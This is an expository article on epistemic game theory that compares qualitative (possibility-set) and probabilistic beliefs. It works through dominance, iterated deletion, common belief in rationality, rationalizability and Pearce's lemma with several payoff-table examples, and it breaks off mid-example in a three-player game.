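# Probabilistic and qualitative belief in games: how the choice between them affects what rational players do

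## Games, dominance and beliefs about other players

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the choices of several people, called players, together determine what each of them gets. Epistemic game theory, a branch that took shape in the 1980s, studies what rational players will do, given assumptions about what each player believes about the others' choices and beliefs. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), held that this requires no special concept of rationality. In his view, other people's acts are facts about an uncertain world, just as natural disasters are, and a player has beliefs about them as she does about anything else.

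Theorists model a player's beliefs about other players in two ways. A probabilistic belief attaches a number to each possibility, so a player can think one choice by her opponent is twice as likely as another. A qualitative belief only separates the possibilities she has ruled out from those she has not. Most game theorists use probabilistic beliefs, while logicians often use qualitative ones. Theorems about the two kinds of belief can be worded identically ("if everyone believes that everyone is rational, then..."), and it takes some work to find out whether their conclusions match.

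### Strategies and payoffs

In a strategic-form game, each player chooses without knowing the others' choices. The game consists of the players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player at every strategy profile, which is a combination of one strategy per player. Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, takes an example from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Sarah and Steven each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything.

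These rules don't yet make a game, because they leave out what the players want. Suppose Sarah cares only about her own money. Then stealing is better for her if Steven splits and makes no difference if he steals. Suppose instead that she likes the even division best and, if she gets nothing, would rather Steven got the money than nobody. Then splitting is better for her whatever Steven does.

One strategy strictly dominates another if it does better whatever the other players do, as splitting does for the fair-minded Sarah. It weakly dominates the other if it never does worse and does better in at least one case, as stealing does for the selfish Sarah. The difference matters once we consider beliefs, because a selfish Sarah who is certain that Steven will steal loses nothing by splitting, even though stealing weakly dominates it.

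Ordinal payoffs only rank the outcomes, so 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 100 describe the same preferences. A ranking is enough to compare two strategies case by case, but choosing between a middling outcome for sure and a coin toss between the best and the worst requires preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if those preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms, one can assign numbers to outcomes so that the player always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. These numbers are called cardinal payoffs, and only their zero point and unit of measurement are arbitrary.

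Most probabilistic game theory assumes cardinal payoffs. In *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, a handbook chapter, Bonanno (2015) warns that moving from ordinal to cardinal payoffs assumes more about each player's preferences. Because the theory normally takes the game to be common knowledge, it also assumes that each player knows her opponents' attitudes to risk, which is a strong assumption when the players are strangers, as on a game show.

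Cardinal payoffs also allow for mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over a player's ordinary, or pure, strategies, such as heads with probability 60 percent and tails with 40 percent. Whether people really choose by randomizing is disputed. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, assume that players always choose pure strategies, and interpret a mixture as the other players' uncertainty about the choice. Mixtures still matter for dominance. A mixture strictly dominates a pure strategy if it has a higher expected payoff against every combination of the other players' strategies, and this can happen even when no other pure strategy strictly dominates that strategy.

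### Deleting strategies in rounds

A player who expects her opponent to avoid strictly dominated strategies can ignore those strategies. Some of her own strategies may then become strictly dominated. Iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies repeats this reasoning until no strictly dominated strategies remain. Bonanno's chapter illustrates it with the following game, in which Player 1 picks the row, Player 2 picks the column, and each cell gives Player 1's payoff first.

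| | h | g | f | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 4 | 6, 3 |
| B | 5, 1 | 0, 2 | 6, 3 | 5, 4 |
| C | 4, 0 | 6, 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 0 |
| D | 6, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 0 |

The first round eliminates only h, because g gives Player 2 a higher payoff in every row. Row D was a best response only to h, and once h is gone, C strictly dominates D, so the second round eliminates D. D was the only row in which g did as well as f, so f now strictly dominates g, and the third round eliminates g. A then dominates C, which is eliminated last. Rows A and B and columns e and f remain, and no remaining strategy dominates another.

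### States, events and common belief

Each round of deletion leans on one more layer of belief: about the other player's rationality, about her beliefs concerning one's own rationality, and so on. To state such things exactly, theorists use a model made of states. A state is a full description of what the players choose and believe, and an event is a set of states, such as all those in which Player 1 chooses A. At every state each player has a possibility set, which contains the states she considers possible there. She believes an event when it holds throughout that set. In the notation of Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, if P(ω) is the possibility set at state ω, then the event that she believes E is

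BE = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}.

The usual conditions are that a player's possibility set is never empty, so she can't believe both an event and its opposite, and that she is right about what she believes and doesn't believe. In models of games, she is also certain of her own choice. But the set need not contain the actual state, so she can be wrong about the other players. Adding the truth axiom, the requirement that whatever she believes is true, turns belief into knowledge.

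The probabilistic version adds a probability distribution that gives positive probability to every state in the possibility set and none to states outside it. Belief then means probability 1. In a finite model, the player believes exactly the same events as in the qualitative version, and the probabilities are extra information.

The chapter's model of the four-by-four game has five states, w1 to w5. Every possibility set in it contains a single state, so probabilistic and qualitative belief cannot differ, and a rational choice is a best response to what the player is sure the other will do.

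| State | Player 1 chooses | Player 2 chooses | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | B | e | w1 | w1 |
| w2 | A | e | w2 | w1 |
| w3 | A | g | w2 | w4 |
| w4 | D | g | w5 | w4 |
| w5 | D | h | w5 | w5 |

At w3, Player 1 plays A because he is sure that Player 2 is playing e, and no other action would give him a higher payoff against e. Player 2 plays g because she is sure that he is playing D, and no other action would give her a higher payoff against D. Both players are rational, though their beliefs about each other's actions are false, and each believes that the other is rational. But Player 1 also believes that Player 2 believes that he is irrational. He is sure that the state is w2, where Player 2 is sure that it is w1. At w1, Player 1 plays B although he is sure that Player 2 is playing e, against which B gives him 5 and A would give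 him 6.

Common belief rules out such cases at every depth. An event is common belief when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Equivalently, the event holds at every state that can be reached from the actual state in one or more steps, where each step leads to a state that some player considers possible at the current one. State w1, where Player 1 is irrational, can be reached from w3, so rationality is not common belief at w3. At w3, Player 2 plays g, which iterated deletion removes in its third round.

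### What an epistemic characterization proves

The central theorems of the field match an assumption about beliefs with a set of strategy profiles. For the assumption "rationality is common belief", Bonanno asks for a set of profiles with two properties:

- (A) in every model of the game, at every state where rationality is common belief, the players choose a profile in the set;
- (B) for every profile in the set, some model has a state where the players choose that profile and rationality is common belief.

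Together, (A) and (B) determine exactly one set. Neither is very informative alone, since the set of all profiles trivially satisfies (A) and the empty set satisfies (B). *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) quotes the economist Adam Brandenburger as saying that, when both hold, the assumption "identifies this set (and no smaller set) of strategies".

(A) is usually easier to prove than (B), which requires constructing the beliefs. For common belief in rationality, this is always possible in finite games, but Zoble shows that with infinitely many strategies it can depend on the axioms of set theory. If the continuum hypothesis holds, there is a game in which a strategy survives deletion but no suitable beliefs support it.

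(B) doesn't imply that people who play a listed profile hold the beliefs in question. As Dekel and Siniscalchi point out, a player might choose a strategy "just because" she wanted to. They prefer to read these theorems as describing what one could say about play if all one knew about the players' beliefs was that they satisfied the assumption.

### How the research programme arose

Until the 1980s the dominant idea about what rational players do was Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only her own. Many games have several equilibria, and a large literature tried to separate the good ones from the bad. Two papers in the July 1984 issue of *Econometrica* instead examined what rationality requires without assuming an equilibrium. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) argued that rationality does not require a Nash equilibrium.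 In his example each player has four strategies, and in the only equilibrium both choose their second. But each player can also justify the first and third. A's choice makes sense if she forecasts a particular choice by B, which makes sense if B forecasts a particular choice by A, and so on until the chain returns to A's original choice.

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently developed the same concept, rationalizability. Both assumed that players maximize expected payoff, but Bernheim's formal "system of beliefs" is partly qualitative. It uses sets to represent which strategies a player thinks possible for an opponent, which ones she thinks the opponent thinks possible for a third player, and so on. Bernheim uses probabilities only to determine whether a strategy is a best response.

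The 1984 papers expressed common belief in rationality indirectly, through the strategies that survive it. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, connected this idea to equilibrium. They also let a player believe that her opponents' choices are correlated, whereas Bernheim and Pearce had required independence. This difference arises only with three or more players. Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, built the infinite hierarchy of probabilistic beliefs into the model and proved both directions of a characterization. They also matched layers of belief to rounds of deletion. A rational player who believes that everyone is rational, and nothing further, is sure to choose a strategy that survives two rounds. Player 2's g at w3, for example, survives two rounds and is deleted in the third.

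In 1994, Stalnaker moved the analysis to models with states, in which players can hold false beliefs, though their beliefs were still probabilistic. Characterizations without probabilities appeared from about 2008. Bonanno's *A Syntactic Approach to Rationality in Games* uses ordinal payoffs and two alternative axioms of rationality. Under the weaker axiom, a player is irrational if she chooses a strategy while believing that another is better. Trost's *An Epistemic Characterization of Iterated Deletion of Inferior Strategy Profiles* extends the result for the stronger axiom to models that describe each player by her preferences.

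### Two games and the question they raise

Two small games show where probabilistic and qualitative beliefs might lead rational players to act differently. In both, Row picks the row and Column picks the column, and Row's payoff is listed first. In Game 1, Row has two risky strategies and a safe one.

Game 1

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game 2, which comes from Bonanno's chapter, is full of ties.

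Game 2

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| b | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

In a given game, an assumption about the players, such as common belief in rationality, can be expressed with possibility sets or with probabilities. Each version gives a set of strategy profiles consistent with the assumption. Are the two sets the same, and if not, what causes the difference?

The second half of that question is harder, because changing how belief is represented can also change the logic of belief. Someone with a possibility set who believes each of several events also believes that they all hold together, whereas someone who counts as believing whatever she thinks at least 90 percent likely may not. The change can also affect which decision rules can be stated. With only a possibility set, Row can ask whether M would do better than B in every case she considers possible, but not whether it would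 do better on average. Comparing averages also requires cardinal payoffs, so a switch to probabilities often brings an unacknowledged switch in payoffs, and a difference in the results may come from the payoffs alone.

The third thing that can change is how players revise their beliefs when they learn something, though the difference may be smaller than it looks. Battigalli and Bonanno observe that Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities, has a purely qualitative part. When the news is compatible with what a player believed, she keeps the possibilities that fit it and drops the rest. A player with a possibility set can do the same. When the news contradicts everything she considered possible, neither the set nor the probabilities determine what she should believe next, and the theorist has to add a rule.

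## Qualitative belief: choosing with a set of possibilities

A possibility set is enough to define an irrational choice. Common belief that nobody makes such a choice leads to iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, without any use of probabilities. But a strategy is deleted only if a pure strategy dominates it, and Game 1 shows that this restriction can make a large difference.

### Conditions on the sets

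Write Pᵢ(w) for player i's possibility set at state w, so that she believes an event E there when Pᵢ(w) ⊆ E. Models of games usually impose four conditions:

- consistency: Pᵢ(w) is never empty;
- positive introspection: if w′ is in Pᵢ(w), then Pᵢ(w′) ⊆ Pᵢ(w);
- negative introspection: if w′ is in Pᵢ(w), then Pᵢ(w) ⊆ Pᵢ(w′);
- certainty of one's own choice: player i chooses the same strategy at w and at every state in Pᵢ(w).

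Positive introspection rules out cases where she believes something without being sure that she believes it. For example, at w she might believe that v is not the actual state, but consider possible a state w′ at which she would not exclude v. Negative introspection rules out the reverse, where she has not excluded v but thinks she may have. Together, the two conditions make her possibility set the same at every state she considers possible. Apt and Zvesper (2018) impose them in that form in *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*.

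Players in these models are certain of their own choices, which fits the stage the models describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls this stage ex interim, when the players have made their decisions but have not yet learned what the others decided.

These conditions don't include the truth axiom, which says that whatever a player believes is true. Game theorists often add it, but it is a strong assumption when players choose simultaneously. If Sarah is sure that Steven will split and he steals, she was wrong about Steven, but it doesn't follow that she chose irrationally. Her own choice is the only one she can't be wrong about. If she believed she was choosing s while choosing t, she would also believe she was choosing t, and there is no state at which she chooses both.

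### A weak rule of rationality

The rule in Bonanno's handbook chapter counts very few choices as irrational. Let o(w′) stand for the strategies that the other players choose at state w′, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Her choice of s at state w is irrational if there is some other strategy t for which

uᵢ(t, o(w′)) > uᵢ(s, o(w′)) for every w′ in Pᵢ(w).

A player's strategy s is rational if, for each alternative, there is some state she considers possible at which s does at least as well. This can be a different state for each alternative, so s can be rational without being the best strategy at any state. Hillas and Samet (2020), in *Dominance rationality*, study the same rule for players who have knowledge. Following Robert Aumann, they describe a player who follows it as one who does not knowingly play a strategy that yields less than another would have.

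Ordinal payoffs suffice here because the rule uses only the order of the payoffs. Its one substantive assumption is that the others' choices stay the same when we imagine the player switching from s to t. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Defecting is better against either choice, so cooperating is irrational for every possibility set. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry points out that cooperating may be rational for someone who thinks her opponent will match whatever she does, but the rule excludes this belief by holding the opponent's choice fixed.

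### The deletions in the four-by-four game

Bonanno's game from the previous section shows how common belief turns this rule into rounds of deletion. If rationality is common belief at a state in any model of the game, then both players are rational at every state reachable from that state.

At a reachable state, Player 2 does not play h, because g gives her more in all four rows and therefore at every state she could consider possible. The states that Player 1 considers possible at a reachable state are also reachable, so Player 2 does not play h at any of them. C gives him 6, 3 and 5 against g, f and e, while D gives him 3, 2 and 2, so choosing D would be irrational.

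The last two rounds follow in the same way. Player 2 considers only reachable states possible, and Player 1 does not play D at any of them, so f would give her more than g at each of these states. Once g is also eliminated, A is better than C at every state Player 1 considers possible. Therefore, at every reachable state, Player 1 plays A or B and Player 2 plays e or f.

### The proof for any finite game

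The general theorem is the qualitative counterpart of what the Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory. In a finite game with ordinal payoffs, the strategy profiles consistent with common belief of rationality are exactly those that survive iterated deletion of strategies strictly dominated by a pure strategy. Bonanno proves the two directions of this characterization in turn.

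For property (A), let w₀ be a state at which rationality is common belief, and let R be the set of states reachable from w₀ in one or more steps. Every player is rational at every state in R.

1. Suppose that at some state w in R, player i chooses a strategy s that the first round deletes. Some t then does better than s against every combination of the others' strategies. So t does better at every state in Pᵢ(w), and player i is irrational at w. This is a contradiction, so nobody in R plays a strategy that the first round deletes.
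2. Suppose that all the strategies played in R survive the first m rounds, and that at some w in R player i plays an s that the next round deletes. Some t then does better than s against every combination of the others' strategies that survived m rounds. Every state in Pᵢ(w) belongs to R, because it is one step from w, and w is reachable from w₀. At all those states the others therefore play strategies that survived m rounds, and t does better than s at each of them. Again player i would be irrational at w. By induction, every strategy played in R survives every round.
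3. Since beliefs can be false, w₀ itself may lie outside R. But Pᵢ(w₀) is not empty, and all its states are in R. Player i plays the same strategy at w₀ as at those states, so her strategy at w₀ survives too. The same goes for every other player.

The second step relies on a property of strict dominance that Hillas and Samet call monotonicity. If t does better than s against every combination in a set, it also does so against every combination in any subset. So s remains strictly dominated even if player i has ruled out many of the combinations that survived m rounds. Weak dominance lacks this property, so a rule based on it needs a different deletion procedure. Monotonicity also explains why strictly dominated strategies can be deleted in any order, or several at a time, without affecting which ones remain.

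For property (B), Bonanno builds a single model that works for all the surviving profiles at once. Its states are the surviving profiles themselves, and at each state the players choose the strategies in that profile. Player i considers possible every surviving profile that contains her own strategy. In the four-by-four game this gives four states:

| State | Player 1 considers possible | Player 2 considers possible |
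|---|---|---|
| (A, e) | (A, e), (A, f) | (A, e), (B, e) |
| (A, f) | (A, e), (A, f) | (A, f), (B, f) |
| (B, e) | (B, e), (B, f) | (A, e), (B, e) |
| (B, f) | (B, e), (B, f) | (A, f), (B, f) |

Player 1 always considers both e and f possible. His best reply to e is A and his best reply to f is B, so no strategy does better than A, or better than B, against both e and f. Likewise, Player 2 always considers both A and B possible, and her best reply to A is f and to B is e. Both players are therefore rational at all four states, so rationality is common belief at each of them.

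In general, suppose that player i were irrational at some state of such a model. Then some strategy t would do better than her strategy s against every surviving combination of the others' strategies. If t had survived, another round would have deleted s. But t may have been deleted in an earlier round, a case that Bonanno's proof does not cover. Hillas and Samet note that this makes no difference in a finite game, because whenever some strategy dominates s, some surviving strategy does too. The strategy that dominated t when t was deleted does better than t against the surviving combinations, and so better than s. If that strategy was also deleted, the one that dominated it does better than s too. Since there are finitely many strategies, this chain must end at one that survived.

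Every player in this model considers the actual state possible, so all the players' beliefs are true. Replacing belief with knowledge would therefore not exclude any more profiles under the weak rule.

### What the proof needs

The assumption that players are certain of their own choices matters most in the third step. Apt and Zvesper do not make it, so they must assume that rationality is both common belief and true. We can see why by adding a fifth state to the table above. At this state, both players consider possible exactly what they consider possible at (A, e), but Player 2 actually plays h. Rationality is common belief at the new state, because every state reachable from it lies in the old model. Yet Player 2 plays a strictly dominated strategy while believing that she is playing e.

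The same step also relies on consistency, the assumption that a player's possibility set is never empty. If every player's possibility set were empty at some state, the players would believe everything there, including that everyone was rational, and they could be playing anything.

The proof that players choose surviving profiles doesn't use the two introspection conditions. These conditions ensure that if rationality is commonly believed, it is also true. At every state a player considers possible, she has the same possibility set and makes the same choice as at the actual state. So if she believes that her choice is rational, it is rational at the actual state, even though she may have false beliefs about what the others do.

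It also matters that the rule compares a choice with all the strategies the player started with, not just those that remain in the smaller game she believes she is playing. Because she is certain of her own choice, that smaller game contains only one strategy of hers, so there is no alternative that could be better. Apt and Zvesper prove that with this narrower comparison, even common knowledge of rationality may rule out no strategy profiles.

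A related problem arises in infinite games. Suppose a player names a whole number and receives that many dollars. Each number is strictly dominated by the next. But if we first delete every number except 1, then 1 survives because all the larger numbers are gone. Comparing each strategy with all the original ones, including those already deleted, avoids this, though Apt and Zvesper note that in some infinite games the deletion has to continue even after infinitely many rounds.

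### Every profile in Game 1 survives

In Game 1, T gives Row 3 against L and 0 against R, M does the reverse, and B gives 1 against either. Column does better with R than with L only if Row plays B. No row strictly dominates another, and neither column strictly dominates the other, so deletion removes nothing and all six strategy profiles are consistent with common belief of rationality.

If Row considers both L and R possible, B is rational, even though it is not the best reply to either column, because no single strategy does better than B against both. T does better than B against L, but against R it gives her 0 where B gives 1. M does better than B against R but worse against L. If Row were sure of L, only T would be rational, and if she were sure of R, only M would be.

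M is rational only if Row considers R possible, and R is rational only if Column considers B possible. If B were irrational for every belief Row might have, common belief of rationality would therefore rule out B, then R, then M, and (T, L) would be the only one of the six profiles that could still occur.

### The rule as an axiom

Bonanno also states the rule in modal logic, the logic of operators such as "player i believes that". Here the basic sentences are of two kinds: "player i chooses s" and "t is better than s for player i". The latter is true at a state if t would give her a higher payoff than s against what the others actually choose there. The axiom, which has one instance for every player and every pair of her strategies, is

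s → ¬Bᵢ(t ≻ᵢ s).

Under this axiom, if player i chooses s, then she does not believe that t is better for her than s. This is the weak rule again, since believing something means that it is true throughout her possibility set. In the five-state model of the previous section, the axiom fails at w1, where Player 1 plays B while believing that A is better. It also fails at w5, where Player 2 is sure of D but plays h, which gives her 1 against D, when g would give her 3.

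The informal version of the axiom in Bonanno's earlier paper, about choosing a strategy "while believing that another strategy is better", has two readings, depending on the position of the belief operator. Row's choice of B in Game 1 shows the difference. Row believes that some strategy or other is better than B, because T is better if Column plays L and M is better if Column plays R. In symbols, she believes (T ≻ B) ∨ (M ≻ B). But she believes neither T ≻ B nor M ≻ B. The axiom forbids choosing s only when there is a particular t that the player believes to be better than s, so it doesn't rule out Row's choice of B.

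Although the axiom does not mention common belief, adding it makes the rule common belief, because players in this logic believe every theorem. Everyone believes that everyone follows the rule, everyone believes that too, and so on. Bonanno proves that in any model where the axiom holds at every state, the players choose a surviving profile at every state, and that some such model contains all the surviving profiles.

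### Is the rule too permissive?

One objection is that the rule ignores how likely the possibilities are. Suppose Row is almost sure that Column will play L but hasn't ruled out R. M then counts as rational because it is the best reply to R, even though it will almost certainly give her nothing.

This is partly a complaint about the model, which gives a player who is "almost sure" of L the same possibility set as one who has no idea what Column will do. Adding probabilities would not settle every case if the payoffs were still only ordinal. If B paid 2.9 instead of 1, Row's ranking of the outcomes would be the same, but B would look like a sensible choice for anyone with real doubts about Column.

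One could make the qualitative theory stricter without adding probabilities. Bonanno and Tsakas (2017), in *Qualitative analysis of common belief of rationality in strategic-form games*, place increasingly restrictive conditions on models of qualitative belief and obtain two deletion procedures that are finer than iterated strict dominance. Bonanno and Tsakas (2018), in *Common belief of weak-dominance rationality in strategic-form games*, study a stricter rule based on weak dominance. These refinements matter in games with ties, such as Game 2, where the weak rule allows all four profiles. They don't delete B in Game 1, because neither T nor M does at least as well as B against both columns.

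The better defence of the weak rule is that it is so permissive that its deletions are hard to dispute. Hillas and Samet argue that rationality without probabilistic beliefs is conceptually more elementary, since deriving a player's subjective probabilities takes a more elaborate theory than comparing payoffs case by case. A player who has probabilities and maximizes her expected payoff also never breaks the weak rule, because if t does better than s at every state she considers possible, it does better on average, whatever the probabilities are. So common belief in expected-payoff maximization excludes everything that common belief in the weak rule excludes, and it may well exclude more, possibly including B.

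## Probabilistic belief: choosing by expected utility

If Row assigns probabilities to L and R in Game 1, B is never her best choice, because T or M has a higher expected payoff whatever those probabilities are. The weak qualitative rule allows six profiles, but only (T, L) remains if there is common belief that both players maximize expected payoff.

### Types and expected payoffs

A player's type is her probability distribution over the states of a model. John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967–68. If p is player i's type at state w, then p(w′) is the probability she assigns to w′. She has the same type at every state to which she assigns positive probability at w, so she is certain of her own beliefs. As before, those states form her possibility set, and belief means probability 1.

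Here is a model of Game 1 with four states, one for each combination of M or B with L or R. Each player has two types.

| Player and choice | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Row, when she plays M | 1/4 on (M, L), 3/4 on (M, R) |
| Row, when she plays B | 1/2 on (B, L), 1/2 on (B, R) |
| Column, when he plays L | 2/3 on (M, L), 1/3 on (B, L) |
| Column, when he plays R | 1/3 on (M, R), 2/3 on (B, R) |

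When Row plays M, she thinks R three times as likely as L. Her type also gives her beliefs about Column's beliefs. She thinks that with probability 3/4 Column is playing R and considers B twice as likely as M, and that with probability 1/4 he is playing L and considers M twice as likely as B. Her beliefs about his beliefs about her beliefs can be worked out in the same way, and so on without limit.

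A type connects the other player's choice with his beliefs, and we need that connection to tell whether a player believes the other is rational. Dekel and Siniscalchi illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and want to match. Suppose Player 1 thinks that Player 2 is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and equally likely to be sure that she is choosing heads or that she is choosing tails. We can't tell from this whether she believes he is rational. She might think that he always picks the side he expects her to pick, which is rational, or that he always picks the other side, which is not.

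A player's choice of s at state w is rational in the expected-payoff sense if, for every alternative t,

Σ p(w′) uᵢ(s, o(w′)) ≥ Σ p(w′) uᵢ(t, o(w′)),

where both sums run over her possibility set and o(w′) is again what the others choose at w′. In other words, s must be a best reply to her beliefs about the others' choices.

In the model above, when Row plays M her expected payoff is 2.25, compared with 0.75 from T and 1 from B, so she is rational. When she plays B she gets 1, but either T or M would give her an expected payoff of 1.5, so she is irrational. Column is rational at every state, but he always assigns a probability of at least 1/3 to Row's playing B, so he never believes that she is rational. Under the weak qualitative rule, by contrast, both players are rational at all four states, and this is common belief.

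No other probabilities would have made B rational. Let q be the probability that Row assigns to L. Then the expected payoff is 3q from T, 3(1 − q) from M and 1 from B. B does at least as well as T only if q is at most 1/3, and at least as well as M only if q is at least 2/3, so no q satisfies both. The weak rule lets Row use one possibility to justify B over T and another to justify B over M, but to maximize expected payoff, she needs a single value of q that justifies B over both.

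### Pearce's lemma

Dominance also shows that B is irrational. A fair coin toss between T and M has an expected payoff of 1.5 against either column, so this mixed strategy strictly dominates B. More generally, by Pearce's lemma, a strategy in a finite game is a best reply to no belief exactly when some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. Dekel and Siniscalchi credit this result to both Pearce and a 1950 paper by Gale and Sherman.

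One direction is easy to prove. If a mixture does better than s against every combination of the others' strategies, it has a higher expected payoff than s whatever the player believes. That payoff is an average of the expected payoffs of the pure strategies in the mixture, so under any given belief at least one of those strategies must do better than s.

The other direction is easiest to see by plotting each of Row's strategies as a point, with her payoff against L on the horizontal axis and her payoff against R on the vertical axis. T is at (3, 0), M at (0, 3) and B at (1, 1), and Row's mixed strategies fill the triangle between them. A strategy strictly dominates B if its point lies above and to the right of B, as (1.5, 1.5) does.

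Now suppose B gave 2 in both columns. No point of the new triangle lies above and to the right of (2, 2), and the line x + y = 4 passes through (2, 2) with the whole triangle on one side. This line weights the two columns equally, which corresponds to q = 1/2. With that belief, B has an expected utility of 2, while T and M each have 1.5.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) proves the general case, following a textbook by Fudenberg and Tirole. Suppose that no strategy strictly dominates s and that the other players have k combinations of strategies.

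1. Each of the player's mixed strategies is a point with k coordinates, one for her payoff against each combination. These points form a convex set A, meaning that A contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.
2. Let D be the set of all points that are higher than the point for s in every coordinate. D is convex too, and it doesn't overlap with A, since any shared point would be a strategy that dominates s.
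3. The separating hyperplane theorem then gives weights c₁, …, cₖ, not all zero, and a number d, such that the weighted sum of the coordinates is at most d for every point in A and at least d for every point in D.
4. None of the weights is negative. If one were, we could move a point of D far enough along that coordinate to bring its weighted sum below d. Dividing the weights by their total therefore turns them into probabilities.
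5. The point for s belongs to A, and there are points of D as close to it as we like, so its weighted sum is exactly d. No strategy has a higher one. So s is a best reply to the belief given by these probabilities.

Bernheim used hyperplanes too, while Pearce used the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, according to *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (2024). In Pearce's argument, an imaginary adversary chooses the player's belief to minimize what she can gain by giving up s. If s is not a best reply to any belief, she can gain something whichever belief the adversary chooses. The minimax theorem then implies that a single mixture does better than s against every belief, so this mixture strictly dominates s. Zoble adapts this argument to some infinite games.

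Row need not toss a coin for this to apply, because the mixture only shows that, whatever she believes, T or M would be better than B. If players do randomize, a mixture can itself be dominated even when the pure strategies in it are not. *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies* (Echenique and Friedenberg, 2026) gives an example that reverses Game 1, with a pure strategy dominating a mixture. After one round of deletion, U gives Player 1 a payoff of 4 against L and 0 against C, M gives 0 against L and 4 against C, and D gives 2.1 against either. U and M are both undominated, but a fair coin toss between them averages only 2, so D strictly dominates it. An observer who sees Player 1 choose U can't tell whether she chose it deliberately or by a dominated coin toss. Still, Echenique and Friedenberg prove that deleting mixed strategies takes at most one more round than deleting pure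 ones.

### Common belief and rationalizable strategies

The rationalizable strategies of a game are those that survive repeated rounds of deletion. Each round keeps only the strategies that are a best reply to some belief about the other players' remaining strategies, and the process stops when a round removes nothing. By Pearce's lemma, this is the same as iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies, except that mixed strategies can now dominate too.

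The epistemic theorem is that in a finite game with cardinal payoffs, the strategy profiles consistent with common belief of rationality are exactly the profiles of rationalizable strategies. Rationality here means maximizing expected payoff, and a player may hold any belief about the others' choices, including one that treats those choices as correlated.

The proof of property (A) is similar to the proof for qualitative belief. Suppose that at every state reachable from the actual one, the players' strategies have survived m rounds. A player at such a state gives positive probability only to reachable states, so her strategy is a best reply to a belief about strategies that survived m rounds. Her strategy therefore survives the next round.

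For property (B), we choose for each rationalizable strategy a belief that justifies it, and give that belief to the player whenever she plays the strategy. In Bonanno's four-by-four game, with the payoffs read as cardinal, four such beliefs are enough:

- Player 1 plays A when he is sure of e;
- Player 2 plays e when she is sure of B;
- Player 1 plays B when he is sure of f;
- Player 2 plays f when she is sure of A.

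The states are the four profiles that combine A or B with e or f, the same four that survived in the qualitative analysis. Both players are rational at every state, so there is common belief in rationality, though Player 2 is wrong about Player 1 at (A, e). No mixture can strictly dominate a strategy that is the best reply to some single combination of the others' choices, so the two kinds of deletion can give different results only when a game has compromise strategies like B in Game 1.

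A model may allow fewer profiles than the theorem does, because the players may share further beliefs. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's coordination game, Ann chooses u or d and Bob chooses l or r. Each gets 1 at (u, l) or (d, r) and 0 otherwise. All four strategies are rationalizable, but if a convention makes it common belief that Ann plays u and Bob plays l, only (u, l) remains. Dekel and Siniscalchi show that in any model, the strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in it form a "best-reply set", in which each strategy is a best reply to some belief about the others' strategies in the set. The rationalizable strategies form the largest such set, so someone who doesn't know what else the players believe can safely predict only that they will play rationalizable strategies.

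### Solving Game 1

B is not a best reply to any belief, so a rational Row does not play it. R gives Column more than L only against B, so if he is rational and believes that Row is rational, he plays L. If Row believes all this about Column, she expects L, against which T gives her 3 and M gives her 0. The deletions remove B, then R, then M, leaving only (T, L).

This takes only a few layers of belief, and the players don't need to be certain. Column prefers L as long as he thinks B is less than 50% likely, and Row prefers T as long as she thinks L is more than 50% likely.

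Under the weak rule all six profiles remain, because that rule does not delete B. This first deletion accounts for the whole difference, since the weak rule would also delete R and M once B was deleted. Probability-one belief and qualitative belief coincide in a finite model, so the difference does not come from the meaning of certainty.

### Beliefs about more than one opponent

In a two-player game, a player's belief is a probability distribution over her opponent's strategies. With three players, she also has to consider whether her two opponents' choices are correlated. *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2007) distinguishes three kinds of belief: certainty about a single combination of choices, a separate probability distribution for each opponent, and a probability distribution over combinations. Separate distributions treat the opponents' choices as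 independent, so the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. A distribution over combinations also allows for correlation.

In the standard example, Player 1 chooses U or D, Player 2 chooses L or R, and Player 3 chooses one of four strategies. Player 3's payoffs are:

| | (U, L) | (U, R) | (D, L) | (D, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
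| M2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| M3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| M4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose Player 3 thinks (U, L) and (D, R) are equally likely and rules out the other two combinations. Then M1, M2 and M3 each have an expected payoff of 4, and M4 has an expected payoff of 3, so M2 is a best reply.

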